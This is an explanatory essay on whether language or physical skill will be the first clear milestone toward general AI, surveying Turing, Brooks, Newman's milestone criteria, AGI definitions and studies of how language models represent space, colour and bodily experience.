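# Language or physical skill: which will be the first clear milestone toward general AI, and how long will the other take?

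## What the question asks and where it comes from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. Researchers have pursued something like it since the 1950s, and they still disagree about what would count as reaching it. Part of the disagreement is about whether language or physical skill will come first. A machine might handle language as well as people do while robots still struggle to open doors, or a robot might learn to work in any kitchen it enters before sceptics accept that machines that can talk are intelligent at all. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution, might also arrive before people agree on which test matters.

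*Language competence* here means the ability to converse, reason and do knowledge work through text or speech at the level of a capable adult. *Embodied competence* means the ability to perceive unfamiliar physical surroundings and act in them through a body, at the level of an ordinary person. The language standard is somewhat higher, because it requires a machine to match a competent professional, while the physical standard doesn't require the skill of a surgeon or a gymnast.

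Recent progress in language has come from language models. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, that engineers train to predict how a text continues. It splits text into short units (tokens), turns each token into a list of numbers (an embedding), and computes from those lists which token is likely to come next. By repeating this step, it produces a paragraph or a computer program. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from the AI company Google DeepMind, point out how much this differs from human reading. People take in text through their eyes or fingertips, while a language model receives it directly and loses some detail, which shows in its trouble with spelling.

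A robot works by repeating a loop. Sensors such as cameras and joint gauges measure the surroundings and the robot's own position. A program computes the next movement from those measurements, and actuators, mostly electric motors, carry it out. Then the sensors measure again, often many times a second, because each movement changes the situation and some go wrong.

### Turing's two routes

Researchers have asked where to start since the field began. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed a game, now called the Turing test, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing liked the game partly because it separated a person's intellectual capacities from the physical ones. He wrote that the players may boast about their strength as much as they please, but the interrogator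 cannot demand a practical demonstration.

At the end of his 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", Alan Turing hoped that machines would eventually compete with people "in all purely intellectual fields" and asked which field to begin with. He wrote that many people favoured a very abstract activity such as chess. Another option was to give the machine the best sense organs available and then teach it to understand and speak English, pointing at things and naming them as one does with a child. Turing did not know which was right, but thought "both approaches should be tried".

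Turing proposed sense organs as a means of teaching a machine English, so his list doesn't set language against physical skill. It didn't include a machine that was good only with its hands. He even doubted that the pupil needed much of a body. His child machine would have no legs to go out and fill the coal scuttle, and possibly no eyes. This didn't trouble him, because the example of Helen Keller, the deaf and blind American writer, showed him that education can take place as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions. Engineers eventually got machines to use English by neither of his routes. Language models learned it mostly from written text, without anyone pointing at objects and naming them. Keller's education is the closest parallel in Turing's argument, though her teacher could respond to her, which stored text cannot do.

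Turing also guessed, without measurements, at the relative difficulty of talking and seeing. Estimates of the brain's storage ran from 10<sup>10</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> binary digits. He favoured the lower estimates and supposed that most of the storage held visual impressions, with only a very small fraction used for the higher types of thinking. He wrote that he would be surprised if satisfactory play in the imitation game took more than 10<sup>9</sup> digits, "at any rate against a blind man". So in 1950 he expected talking to need far less storage than seeing.

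Two years earlier, in *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 paper not published until 1970, Turing had considered building a complete imitation person, whose brain might be too large to fit inside its body and so would control it from a distance. According to a 2018 essay by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, Turing concluded that the sensors and motors of the day might not be good enough, so research should begin with games and cryptography, and to a lesser extent with translation and mathematics.

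Brooks concludes that early AI turned to domains with little need for sensing or action because those were the domains within reach. In the early 1960s, a researcher who wanted to give a computer a picture had to photograph the scene on film, make a print, and fix it to a rotating drum, where a single light sensor scanned it point by point. By the late 1970s, a camera could feed an image straight into the computer, but it cost tens of thousands of dollars. Chess moves and algebra could be typed on a keyboard. Some of the field's long attention to symbols and text was therefore due to the difficulty and expense of capturing images, which weakens it as evidence that intelligence lies in symbols and text.

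### Three dates for each competence

"When will robots be able to do housework?" has at least three answers: the date a robot first does it, the date robots do it reliably, and the date large numbers of households use them. The same is true for conversation or legal work. Forecasters who don't specify which date they mean can give answers decades apart even when they expect the same course of events.

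The *timing gap* here is the number of years between the first clear demonstration of one competence and that of the other. Comparing other stages can give a very different figure. Suppose, as an invented example, that a machine first shows language competence in year 0, machines have it reliably by year 3, and it is in wide use by year 5, while the same dates for embodied competence are years 8, 15 and 25. The timing gap is then 8 years, but the gap is 12 years by reliability and 20 by wide use. Comparing the first impressive chatbot with the arrival of robots in most homes gives 25 years.

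Steve Newman, a software engineer, discussed the difficulty of identifying a clear milestone in *Toward Better AI Milestones*, a Second Thoughts blog post whose text dates it to 2023. He warned that the first few new theorems or scientific discoveries from machines might be luck even when they don't look like it, and that confidence should come with several results across a variety of domains. For a household robot, he wanted the chore done "consistently, in several different houses". A clear demonstration therefore comes a little after the first successful video and well before a dependable product.

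Wide use is the least informative of the three dates about what a machine can do. Newman notes that regulation and ordinary friction will keep AI out of many jobs it could already do, and that some employers will deploy it before it is ready.

Turing predicted a first demonstration in about fifty years, when a computer would play the imitation game well enough that an average interrogator had no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. He also predicted that by the end of the century educated opinion would have changed so much that one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". A machine can meet the first forecast without the second coming true.

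### What would make a milestone unambiguous

An *unambiguous milestone* is a demonstrated achievement that informed people, including sceptics, accept as a step to general AI without disputing the test. Few achievements so far have been accepted this way. Newman describes the usual cycle, in which someone proposes a test that seems to require intelligence and someone else writes a program that passes it. People understand how the program works, so they decide that the test never required intelligence. Chess turned out to be playable by tree search, the mechanical examination of possible moves and replies, and critics dismissed fluent conversation as parroting.

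This is partly moving the goalposts, as people complain, but the tests were also bad. Newman offers four criteria for better ones. A milestone should be clearly defined and easy to evaluate. It should indicate real impact on the economy and society. It should bear directly on the question of interest, not on a proxy that is easier to measure. And it should not admit degenerate solutions, which meet the letter of the test but miss its point.

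The bar exam, which American lawyers take before they may practise, is a language test that fails the proxy criterion. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, passed it. Newman judged that the model had passed by absorbing an enormous amount of training material, and that it lacked the memory, reliable extended reasoning and dependable grasp of facts that a practising lawyer needs. His assessment of GPT-4 is now old, but his criticism of the exam doesn't depend on it, because an exam booklet, unlike a client, supplies all the context relevant to a question.

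An earlier degenerate solution dates from 1984, when a publisher brought out *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a book by a simple program called Racter. Anyone who had set "first published book by a machine" as a milestone would have had to declare it passed, even though the book's whimsical prose about a jackal and a crow interested readers only because a computer had produced it.

The best-documented proxy for physical skill is *blocks world*. In 1963 Larry Roberts showed in his MIT doctoral thesis that a program could recover the edges of flat-sided wooden blocks from an image taken under careful lighting. As Brooks tells it, other researchers took this as permission to skip perception. Since it seemed solvable in principle, they could give a program the positions or edges of the blocks and study what came next, such as how an imagined robot should move blocks from one stack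 to another. This simulated world was AI's main test bed for decades. Researchers used it because they could make progress there, not to mislead anyone. But a program's success in it was no evidence of physical skill, because the designers had supplied the perception. A milder version of the same objection applies to a robot that folds towels on its makers' own table.

Newman's physical milestone requires a robot to walk into a random house and do the laundry. "Random" means someone's actual residence that neither the robot nor its developers have seen. The robot may have the help a house-sitter would get, such as a brief talk with the owner about where things are kept. A robot that understood no language would have trouble using that help, so even the purest test of physical skill on Newman's list assumes a little conversation.

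Newman thought that only two of the milestones he considered met every criterion: the laundry and a top result in the Putnam, a notoriously hard mathematics competition for university students. The Putnam is a surprising choice because it is a closed test with tidy answers, much like the bar exam, and its economic impact is hard to see. He seems to have chosen it because milestones in real work have a defect he calls self-pollution. One such milestone is the share of open requests on a software project that an AI can resolve. AI resolves each kind of request as soon as it can, which leaves only the requests it still cannot resolve, so the measured share stays near zero however good the systems become. Laundry avoids this problem because it does not get harder as robots improve.

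A test that meets all four criteria removes the good reasons for rejecting its result, but people may still reject it for other reasons.

### How a definition of AGI can fix the order in advance

Early descriptions of general AI combined mental and physical feats. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, predicted machines that would read Shakespeare and grease a car, according to Scientific American's 2024 article *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* The "coffee test", which people often attribute to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told the magazine that common definitions of AGI lost their connection with the physical world once it became obvious that machines would go on struggling to handle objects.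 By her account, the term came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition doesn't mention bodies, so whether AGI requires physical skill depends on how one measures "most". If physical work makes up less than half the total value of all work, a system could qualify without any physical skill. The answer might differ if one counts hours or occupations instead. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) reported on the company's new statement of principles, which gives AGI less prominence than the 2018 charter did.

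*Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2023), also from Google DeepMind, grades systems from "emerging" to "superhuman" by comparing them with people on a wide range of explicitly nonphysical tasks. It placed the chatbots of 2023 at the lowest level of general AI. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such criteria, summarises Morris and colleagues as holding that the ability to act physically makes a system more general, but that a system can be general without it.

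The most detailed definition comes from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence based on a century of test results, and gives each ability 10 per cent of a total score, with 100 per cent meaning AGI. The test covers vision, hearing, reaction time and speed with a mouse pointer as well as language. It deliberately leaves out motor skills and touch, because the aim is to measure the mind "rather than the quality of its actuators or sensors". Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of language models, is one of the 33 authors, so at least one prominent sceptic agreed to the test before any system had passed it.

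The test was hard even though it left out physical skills. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 57 per cent, with zero for storing new long-term memories. Later models have overtaken both, but these results show how a system can excel at mathematics and reading and still fall short. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) formally concludes that the systems tested in 2025 do not pass, because this kind of definition requires a system to match people across the whole range of abilities.

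The newer framework by Burnell and colleagues partly includes physical skill. It also has ten faculties, and one of them, "generation" (the production of outputs), covers motor control alongside text and speech. The framework mentions touch, smell and the sense of temperature but does not treat them in detail. In one of the profiles it describes, a system matches people when it beats the median of a sample of adults with at least a secondary education on all ten faculties. Whether a system with no body could do so on generation depends on how the scores within that faculty are combined, which Burnell and colleagues do not specify. Superb writing might make up for a lack of motor control if the scores are averaged, but not if each ability has to reach a minimum.

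Other researchers treat action as central. *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (2025), a survey, includes sensorimotor control among the problems that a practical AGI must solve. *Physical AI* (2026) sets a goal of "physical AGI", a system that acts effectively across tasks, environments and different bodies, and that learns new skills when its existing knowledge is not enough, without being redesigned for each task. This goal requires physical action, so a chatbot cannot meet it, however well it reasons.

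*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) objects to definitions of general AI that leave out physical tasks. It argues that these tasks look no harder to specify than mental ones, so excluding them needs a reason, and that "privileging the mental over the physical is a normative choice." Hendrycks and colleagues exclude them because they want to test minds, not hardware. That reason justifies ignoring failures caused by a weak motor or a blurry camera, but it is less convincing when a better program would let the same arm fold a shirt, because then the missing skill is in the computation.

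Two imaginary machines show how much the choice matters. The first, a clerk, has no body but can do any desk job as well as a capable adult. The second, a housekeeper, can cook, clean and do laundry in any home but understands only simple instructions.

| Definition | Could the clerk be AGI? | Could the housekeeper be AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI charter | Depends on how one counts "most" work | No, housework is a small part of all work |
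| Morris, *Levels of AGI* | Yes | No |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Yes, if it also sees, hears and remembers well enough | No, chores earn no points |
| Burnell and colleagues | Depends on the weight of motor control | No, it falls short on reasoning and social faculties |
| *Physical AI* | No | Not without other tasks, places and bodies |

None of these definitions would count a robot housekeeper as AGI for its physical skill alone. Definitions that leave out the body make language competence come first by rule, while those that require a body postpone AGI until one system has both physical skill and a good deal of general ability. A forecast of when AGI will arrive, under any of these definitions, is therefore very little help in predicting which competence people will see first. A forecaster has to estimate a date for each competence separately, under written conditions like those that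 the forecasting site Metaculus attaches to its questions.

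## The view that language comes first

The case for language coming first starts with training data. People have been writing down what they know for thousands of years, and much of it is now on the internet, where companies can collect it cheaply. *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* explains that this record is so valuable because language lets people learn from what others have found out as well as from their own experience. A model trained on text gets the same benefit on an enormous scale. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, cite an estimate that a person would need 20,000 years to read the text used to train OpenAI's GPT-3.

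Text is also compressed. "Glass breaks if you drop it on tile" sums up a great many accidents in eight words. A robot could learn the same thing by dropping glasses, but it would need a supply of glasses to break. The sentence leaves out how tightly to hold a wet glass. People rarely write that down, and robots have no stock of recorded movements comparable to written text from which to learn it.

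### Cheap practice and automatic marking

Language models also learn by practising. In reinforcement learning, engineers give the model a problem, let it make many attempts, score each one, and adjust the network so that the steps in successful attempts become more likely. This works much faster on a computer than with a physical robot. Suppose a robot needs a minute to fold a shirt and have someone crumple it again. Running day and night, it could make 1,440 attempts a day. A model that writes and tests a short program every second on each of a thousand computers would make 86.4 million. Using a thousand robots would narrow the difference to a factor of 60, but someone would have to build and repair them.

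Scoring is easier too. A program can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, check every line of a formal proof, or run code against a set of tests, so nobody has to read the millions of attempts. When a robot folds shirts, a person or a machine has to look at each shirt and decide whether it counts as folded.

Automatic marking is a good reason to expect early mastery of mathematics and code. It is a weaker reason to expect a machine to match a capable adult at everything people do with words, because no program can reliably mark a eulogy or a piece of legal advice. Even where tests exist, a model can pass them without doing what their author wanted, which is a degenerate solution in Newman's sense. The case would be stronger if skill at reasoning carried over from the subjects that a program can mark to those it can't.

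Finally, much valuable work happens entirely at a computer. Language models need huge data centres, but nobody has to build a new machine for each workplace, whereas every additional robot needs its own motors. One data centre can serve an accountant in Lagos and a programmer in Oslo, and its owner can improve the service for both by replacing the model.

*Embodiment AI* (2022), a blog post, says that OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic had a path to AGI that bypassed robotics, and recalls that OpenAI closed its robotics team. It also reports an idea then popular in OpenAI circles, that an AI would be AGI if you could hire it as a remote worker and it did the job as well as a person. This account is second-hand and four years old, but it fits the definition in OpenAI's charter. The blogger preferred a definition that covers everything a person can do, which makes robots necessary.

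People who hold this view may be making either of two claims. The modest claim is that AI will become competent with language before it becomes competent at physical tasks. This is directly supported by how easy it is to get language data and practice. The bolder claim is that a system could become generally intelligent without ever having a body, which depends on how much it can learn about the world from text.

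### Maps made from words

A sceptic could accept all this and still object that a model trained on text learns only about text. The usual reply is that the world shapes what people write, so a model that predicts text well enough will learn some of the world's structure. For example, if a travel diary mentions driving north from Rome until evening, a model with something like a map can guess the next city more easily.

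Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, took this idea literally and tried to extract a map of the world. They fed 39,585 place names to Llama-2, a family of models from Meta, and recorded the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally, at the end of each name. Then they fitted a linear probe, which predicts latitude and longitude as weighted sums of those numbers. If the matrix A holds the activations and Y the true coordinates, the fit chooses the weights W that minimise

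‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term penalises misplaced cities. The second penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise its examples, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. Gurnee and Tegmark then tested the probe on places they had not used to fit it. For the largest model, the probe accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in coordinates worldwide, 86 per cent within the United States and only 36 per cent within New York City.

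The probe could have scored well even if the model represented only which country each place was in, by learning from its examples where the countries lie and putting every city near the middle of the right one. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore left whole countries out of the probe's examples. For each place, the error was the share of places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself, so random guessing gives 0.5. The error rose from 0.07 to 0.16. The probe tended to put the missing countries in the right direction but the wrong position, which Gurnee and Tegmark call weak evidence that the model had learned geography for itself.

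In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) put the names of 188 stars, constellations and other objects into 25 unfinished sentences each, such as "stargazers spot X right beside", none of which mentioned coordinates. In six of the seven open models they tested, a linear probe could recover the objects' positions on a sphere. At its best, the probe accounted for 65 to 85 per cent of the variation, depending on the model, with a median error of 12 to 21 degrees, somewhat more than the radius of a typical constellation. The layout was spherical, since they found no trace of the cut that a flat chart of the sky must have.

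It isn't clear what the models use this map for. When asked directly, they can give celestial coordinates far more accurately than the map would allow. The one model without a clear map, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, placed over 70 per cent of the objects within one degree. The map was also less clear when the sentences weren't about which objects are near each other. A model can evidently give the positions of stars without storing them in a form that a probe can easily read.

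Colour is a harder case, because the similarity of two colours depends on human eyes. In *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, Singh and Chopra (2026) gave several small models descriptions of colours, musical notes, tastes and emotions, and compared distances between the models' activations with people's judgements of similarity. In the middle layers, colours formed a ring much like the human colour wheel and notes formed a smooth arc. Both patterns weakened towards the output. Singh and Chopra warn that this is not evidence of human-like perception. The prompts also contained some of the structure already, because they identified colours by codes such as #9B081A, which states the amounts of red, green and blue, and notes by frequency, which puts them in order.

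In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) used colour names instead, from "dark green" to "garden's darkest night", in several languages. They compared the distances between colours inside six models with those in CIE-LAB, a colour space designed to reflect the differences people see. The scores ran from 0 to 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match. Agreement between languages was much better, at 0.15 to 0.7. The models had learned far more about how people talk about colour than about how colours look.

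### Why the maps appear

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains these maps by counting how often words appear near each other. Let P<sub>ij</sub> be the probability that words i and j appear near each other, and P<sub>i</sub>P<sub>j</sub> the probability expected if they were unrelated. For the names of months, the ratio P<sub>ij</sub>/(P<sub>i</sub>P<sub>j</sub>) depends almost entirely on how far apart the months are. After adjusting for how common each word is, June therefore appears near July about as often as December appears near January.

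A word-embedding model, a simple program that gives each word a list of numbers, learns from such counts alone. In effect, it stores the strongest patterns in the table of ratios. When a table depends only on distance around a cycle, mathematics guarantees that those patterns are sines and cosines. Apart from a scaling factor, month number m then has the coordinates

(cos 2πm/12, sin 2πm/12)

with finer ripples added, and the twelve months lie on a circle. Karkada and colleagues found the same circle in large language models. It survived in the word embeddings even when they deleted every sentence that contained two months, because many other words also follow the calendar.

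Both sides can use this result. The seasons left a pattern in the text, and a program with no experience of seasons recovered it. But the program was little more than a table of word counts and couldn't hold a conversation, so finding such a pattern inside a language model is poor evidence that the model understands what the pattern represents.

A better test is whether a model can use a layout. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (Pan, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on written descriptions of simulated homes. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered about 89 per cent of English questions correctly when the description stated the relevant fact, but only about 23 per cent when it had to work out directions from a new viewpoint. Every model that did well enough on the easy questions to allow a comparison lost more than half its score on the viewpoint questions. Many of the models were small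 or old, and Pan and colleagues left models built for long reasoning to later work.

In a pilot under the same text-only conditions, native speakers of eight languages did no better than the models, scoring zero on the viewpoint questions. Pan and colleagues conclude that the difficulty is keeping a room in memory from a written description. Having a body did not give the human participants the ability that the models lack here.

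### How people and models rate 4,442 words

Xu and colleagues, in *Nature Human Behaviour*, provide the most detailed evidence that text leaves something out. They compared machine ratings of 4,442 English words with human ratings from two existing collections. For the Glasgow Norms, 829 people had rated words on qualities such as pleasantness, excitement and concreteness, and Xu and colleagues used seven of these "non-sensorimotor" dimensions. For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people had rated how much they experience things through six senses, including the sense of the body's internal state, and through actions with five parts of the body. For example, people rated how much they experience "flower" by smelling and through actions of the torso.

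GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini rated the words four times each, with almost the same instructions as the people. The researchers put the pictures and tables into words and specified a format for the answers. The models kept replying that they had no body, so the researchers also had to reword the question to ask to what extent "human beings" experience each thing.

Xu and colleagues measured how closely one person's ratings agree with another's, as a benchmark. They then counted the cases in which they found no sign that a model's ratings agreed less closely with people's ratings than people's ratings did with each other.

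| Dimensions | Cases in which models reached the benchmark | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Senses | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Movement | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

All the successes on the senses and on movement came from GPT-4. Its average ratings correlated with people's at 0.93 for pleasantness, 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for hand and arm actions. The benchmark is fairly lenient because individual raters are erratic, so a model whose ratings are close to the average can agree with each rater better than the raters agree with one another.

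Separate ratings can miss how words relate. Pasta and roses both smell strongly, but pasta is more similar to noodles than to roses. Xu and colleagues therefore also combined the ratings in each domain to calculate the distances between words, and compared the models' distances with people's. For the two OpenAI models, the correlation with people's distances was only about 0.02 lower for the senses than for the non-sensorimotor dimensions, but about 0.21 lower for movement. For the Google models, it was more than 0.2 lower for both the senses and movement.

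The researchers offer two explanations for the poor results on movement: people may describe movement less often, or knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body. The difference matters for the language-first view because more and better text could fix the first problem but not the second.

GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained on text alone. The newer models improved most on the dimensions that people associate with sight, including touch and how easy a thing is to imagine. The strength of that association accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in improvement between the two OpenAI models and 26 per cent between the two Google models. Images probably helped, but GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways too. Images are unlikely to explain why the shortfall on taste fell from 2.79 standardised units in GPT-3.5 to 0.05 in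 GPT-4, because people's ratings of taste have practically no correlation with their ratings of sight.

The four models date from 2023. Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern in the later DeepSeek-V3, but newer research is more mixed. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* (2026), Wu, Conde and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini extra training on human ratings. Its agreement with people on how English words relate to one another in sensory and motor terms rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised the English score to 0.58, so the model had learned more than a list of English answers. Training in a question-and-answer format helped much less, which suggests that some of the gain was skill at the rating task itself. Because the ratings came from people with bodies, Wu and colleagues showed that a modest amount of bodily knowledge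 can reach a model as numbers, but they did not show that ordinary text already contains it.

Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In a task that involved rating 751 nouns on 14 dimensions, the best model's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with people's, compared with an estimated ceiling of 0.89 between people, and larger models did better. In separate experiments, they asked the models to list whatever came to mind for abstract words, and sorted the answers into categories such as bodily, emotional, social and verbal. No model's correlation with people exceeded 0.37, while the human ceiling was above 0.9. The models gave more word associations and fewer feelings than people did, and larger models were not reliably closer to people.

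So recent models can describe much of what people feel and sense when asked about it directly, but they don't use that information the way people do. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) argues, in response to Xu and colleagues, that weak sensory representations in one test don't rule out better ones. The map of the night sky gives some support to this, because it was clear with some prompts and faint with others.

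### Competence without a body

Someone who expects language first can accept all these results and still say that they don't matter, since a person can practise law without a sense of smell. Xu and colleagues cite studies in which people born with little or no sight understand colour words much as sighted people do. Jobs also don't depend on judgements such as how much one experiences a flower with one's torso, and the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues leaves out touch and motor skill.

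This is a good reply as far as office work goes. The comparison with blindness is weaker, because a blind person still has hands, ears and a lifetime of moving about. It shows that a mind can do without one sense, but a language model has to do without nearly all of them. Some written work also depends on bodily knowledge. Instructions for lifting a patient out of bed can read well and still injure someone when followed. If models make mistakes of this kind much more often than people who know the work, the missing knowledge limits their language competence too. Testing the instructions could settle this in a way that ratings of single words can't.

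Some critics accept that language comes first but reject the bolder claim that language alone is enough for general intelligence. *The Missing Root* (2026) says that text training recovered logic, mathematics and code first, the reverse of the order in evolution, but argues that a purely textual model remains blind to spatial form. *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* gives language a central place in human thought but concludes that general intelligence also needs embodiment and a connection between words and things. Neither position gives any reason to expect robots to become capable before conversational AI does.

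On the language-first view, machines should reach language competence first, and robots should later build on it. They would probably do so through a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Xu and colleagues point to an early example, RT-2, as a promising direction. If such a network starts from a language model, it may already encode facts such as that mugs belong in cupboards and knives are sharp, so training on the robot can focus on movement. Robots built this way should then need less practice on an unfamiliar chore than robots that start without a language model. If they need just as much, the lead in language will do little to shorten the gap between the two milestones. Even if they need less, the length of the gap depends on how much of housework is knowledge that people have written down and how much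 is physical skill.

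## The view that only physical competence can settle the matter

Critics who think that fluent language does not settle whether a machine is generally intelligent make three different claims, and often fail to distinguish them. The first is that a machine needs a body to become generally intelligent. The second is that language models lack something that comes from learning from the physical world. The third is that a machine needs a body to convince people that it is generally intelligent.

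One of these claims could be true while another is false. A machine trained only on text might reason as well as a person, yet sceptics might not believe it until they saw it run a kitchen. Or language models might lack physical knowledge that engineers could give them with video, without building a robot. Only the claim about convincing people is directly about what would make a milestone unambiguous.

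### A body as the way to become intelligent

*Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) made the classic case for starting with the body. Most AI researchers then accepted the *symbol system hypothesis*, which holds that intelligence consists of manipulating symbols by rules, whatever the symbols stand for. On that view, perception is a separate job that supplies the symbols. Brooks instead proposed the *physical grounding hypothesis*, which holds that an intelligent system's representations must be grounded in the physical world. Its builders therefore have to connect it to the world through sensors and actuators, rather than rely on typed input and output.

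One of the MIT robots Brooks described, Herbert, wandered around offices and took empty soda cans from people's desks. It had no central plan. A laser system that detected can-shaped objects steered the robot until its arm faced one, but sent no message to the arm. The arm's programs monitored the wheels and started to search when the wheels stopped. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, so a person could hand Herbert a can and the robot would take it as if it had found the can itself. Brooks summed up the principle as "the world is its own best model". The world is always up to date, so a robot that senses it often enough has little need for a stored description.

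Brooks argued from evolution that intelligence has to begin this way. By his dates, single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, vertebrates 550 million years ago, humans in roughly their present form 2.5 million years ago, and writing less than 5,000 years ago. More than 99.9 per cent of the history of life therefore passed before humans appeared. Brooks inferred that language and reasoning must be fairly simple once a creature can move about, sense its surroundings and stay alive. He rejected the opposite reading, that symbols were the crucial invention because everything sped up after them, and that engineers can therefore skip the earlier stages. His reason was that robots that relied on symbols performed worse than physically grounded ones.

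That comparison was between two kinds of robot, so it is poor evidence about how far a machine that isn't a robot can get. Language models have since learned to write essays and computer programs without any of the abilities that Brooks thought had to come first. A defender of Brooks could answer that the models learned from text written by people who did have those abilities. This is true, but if writing can pass on the results of evolution's long preparation, engineers don't have to repeat it. The evolutionary record is better evidence for Moravec's paradox, the observation that perception and movement are harder for machines than adult reasoning, than for any rule about which must come first.

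Brooks admitted that both schools were relying on hope. Traditional researchers had shown sophisticated reasoning in very simple settings and hoped it would extend to messy ones, while his own group had shown simple behaviour in messy settings and hoped it would extend to sophisticated tasks. The title of his paper was a plea for patience while his group tried. He wrote that nobody complains that a medical program can't climb mountains, and that it is just as unfair to dismiss an elephant's intelligence because it doesn't play chess.

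The idea is popular again. Wladawsky-Berger (2026), on his blog, quotes a recent post in which Brooks wrote that the term "embodied AI" is "having its moment in the sun". *Position* (Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl, 2024), a call for embodied AI from three researchers at the Chinese company Huawei, argues that only agents that live in the world and learn by interacting with it can truly understand. It describes language models as static products of a dataset that other people selected. It adds that these models produce plausible falsehoods because they have no stake in whether their output is true.

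Paolo and colleagues support this with a 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein, in which one kitten's movements drove a carousel while a second kitten rode passively. Both received the same visual input, but only the active kitten's vision developed normally. This is good evidence that a young animal has to control its own movement to learn to see. But the passive kitten also had a body. It lacked control, which a program can have over a simulated world or a computer.

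In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a report on an August 2025 workshop, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence, though not necessarily sufficient. They reason that the only agents everyone agrees are intelligent have bodies, and that complex behaviour in octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees forms a continuum with human behaviour. They suggest that language models may already show "simulated" general intelligence, and that a body may be the key to actual general intelligence. This distinction matters to a forecaster only if the two kinds behave differently.

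The appeal to known examples is weak. Every agreed example of intelligence is also made of living cells, but few engineers conclude that an intelligent machine needs them.

Deepak Pathak, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, reaches a similar view from building robots. "Physicality, action, is the base framework for building intelligence," he says in TheWrap's *This Professor Has a Path Toward Human-Level AI. It Isn’t LLMs*. He thinks a machine should learn to sense and move before it learns to talk, as animals did, and compares starting with language to giving students the answers to a test without teaching the course. Pathak has a commercial interest in this view because he co-founded Skild AI, which is building a general-purpose "brain" for robots and had announced $300 million of funding the month before the article appeared. His method also fits his claim imperfectly, because at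 least part of the foundation comes from practicing actions without a physical body. According to TheWrap, his robots first learn to move in simulation, by repeated failure, and he then transfers the trained network to a physical machine.

### What a reader of text might be missing

The claim that language models lack something often rests on a puzzle from Harnad's *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). Suppose you had to learn Chinese using only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. You would look up one meaningless symbol and find more meaningless symbols. You might just manage to learn it as a second language, as code-breakers do, by relying on your first language and your experience of the world. But Harnad argued that you could never learn it this way as a first language, even with the whole of Chinese literature. The dictionary lacks *grounding*, the connection between symbols and the things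 in the world that they stand for.

His proposed solution starts with the senses. The system stores copies of what its sensors receive, which let it judge how alike two horses look. It then learns which features separate horses from mules, donkeys and anything else it might confuse with them, and attaches the name "horse" to those features. Suppose it learns "stripes" in the same way. It can now make use of a definition:

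zebra = horse + stripes

and could recognise the first zebra it ever saw. Only a basic vocabulary therefore needs direct contact with the world, because other words inherit their grounding through descriptions. Harnad thought that neural networks might learn the features. He left motor skills out of the paper, although he expected them to matter as much as the senses.

Harnad also wrote that, strictly speaking, grounding is a problem for theories of the mind and not for AI in general, a limit that later critics often leave out. If symbols alone produced all the performance engineers wanted, the engineers would have no reason to require that the symbols mean anything to the machine. He thought grounding might still improve performance, especially in robotics and machine vision.

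Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), applied the puzzle to language models. They define meaning as a relation

M ⊆ E × I

where E is the set of expressions in a language and I is the set of communicative intents, the things that speakers want to get across. Each pair (e, i) in M matches an expression with an intent that it can evoke, and to understand an expression is to recover i from e. A model trained only on text receives examples of e but never of i. Bender and Koller conclude that it cannot learn M, however much text it processes.

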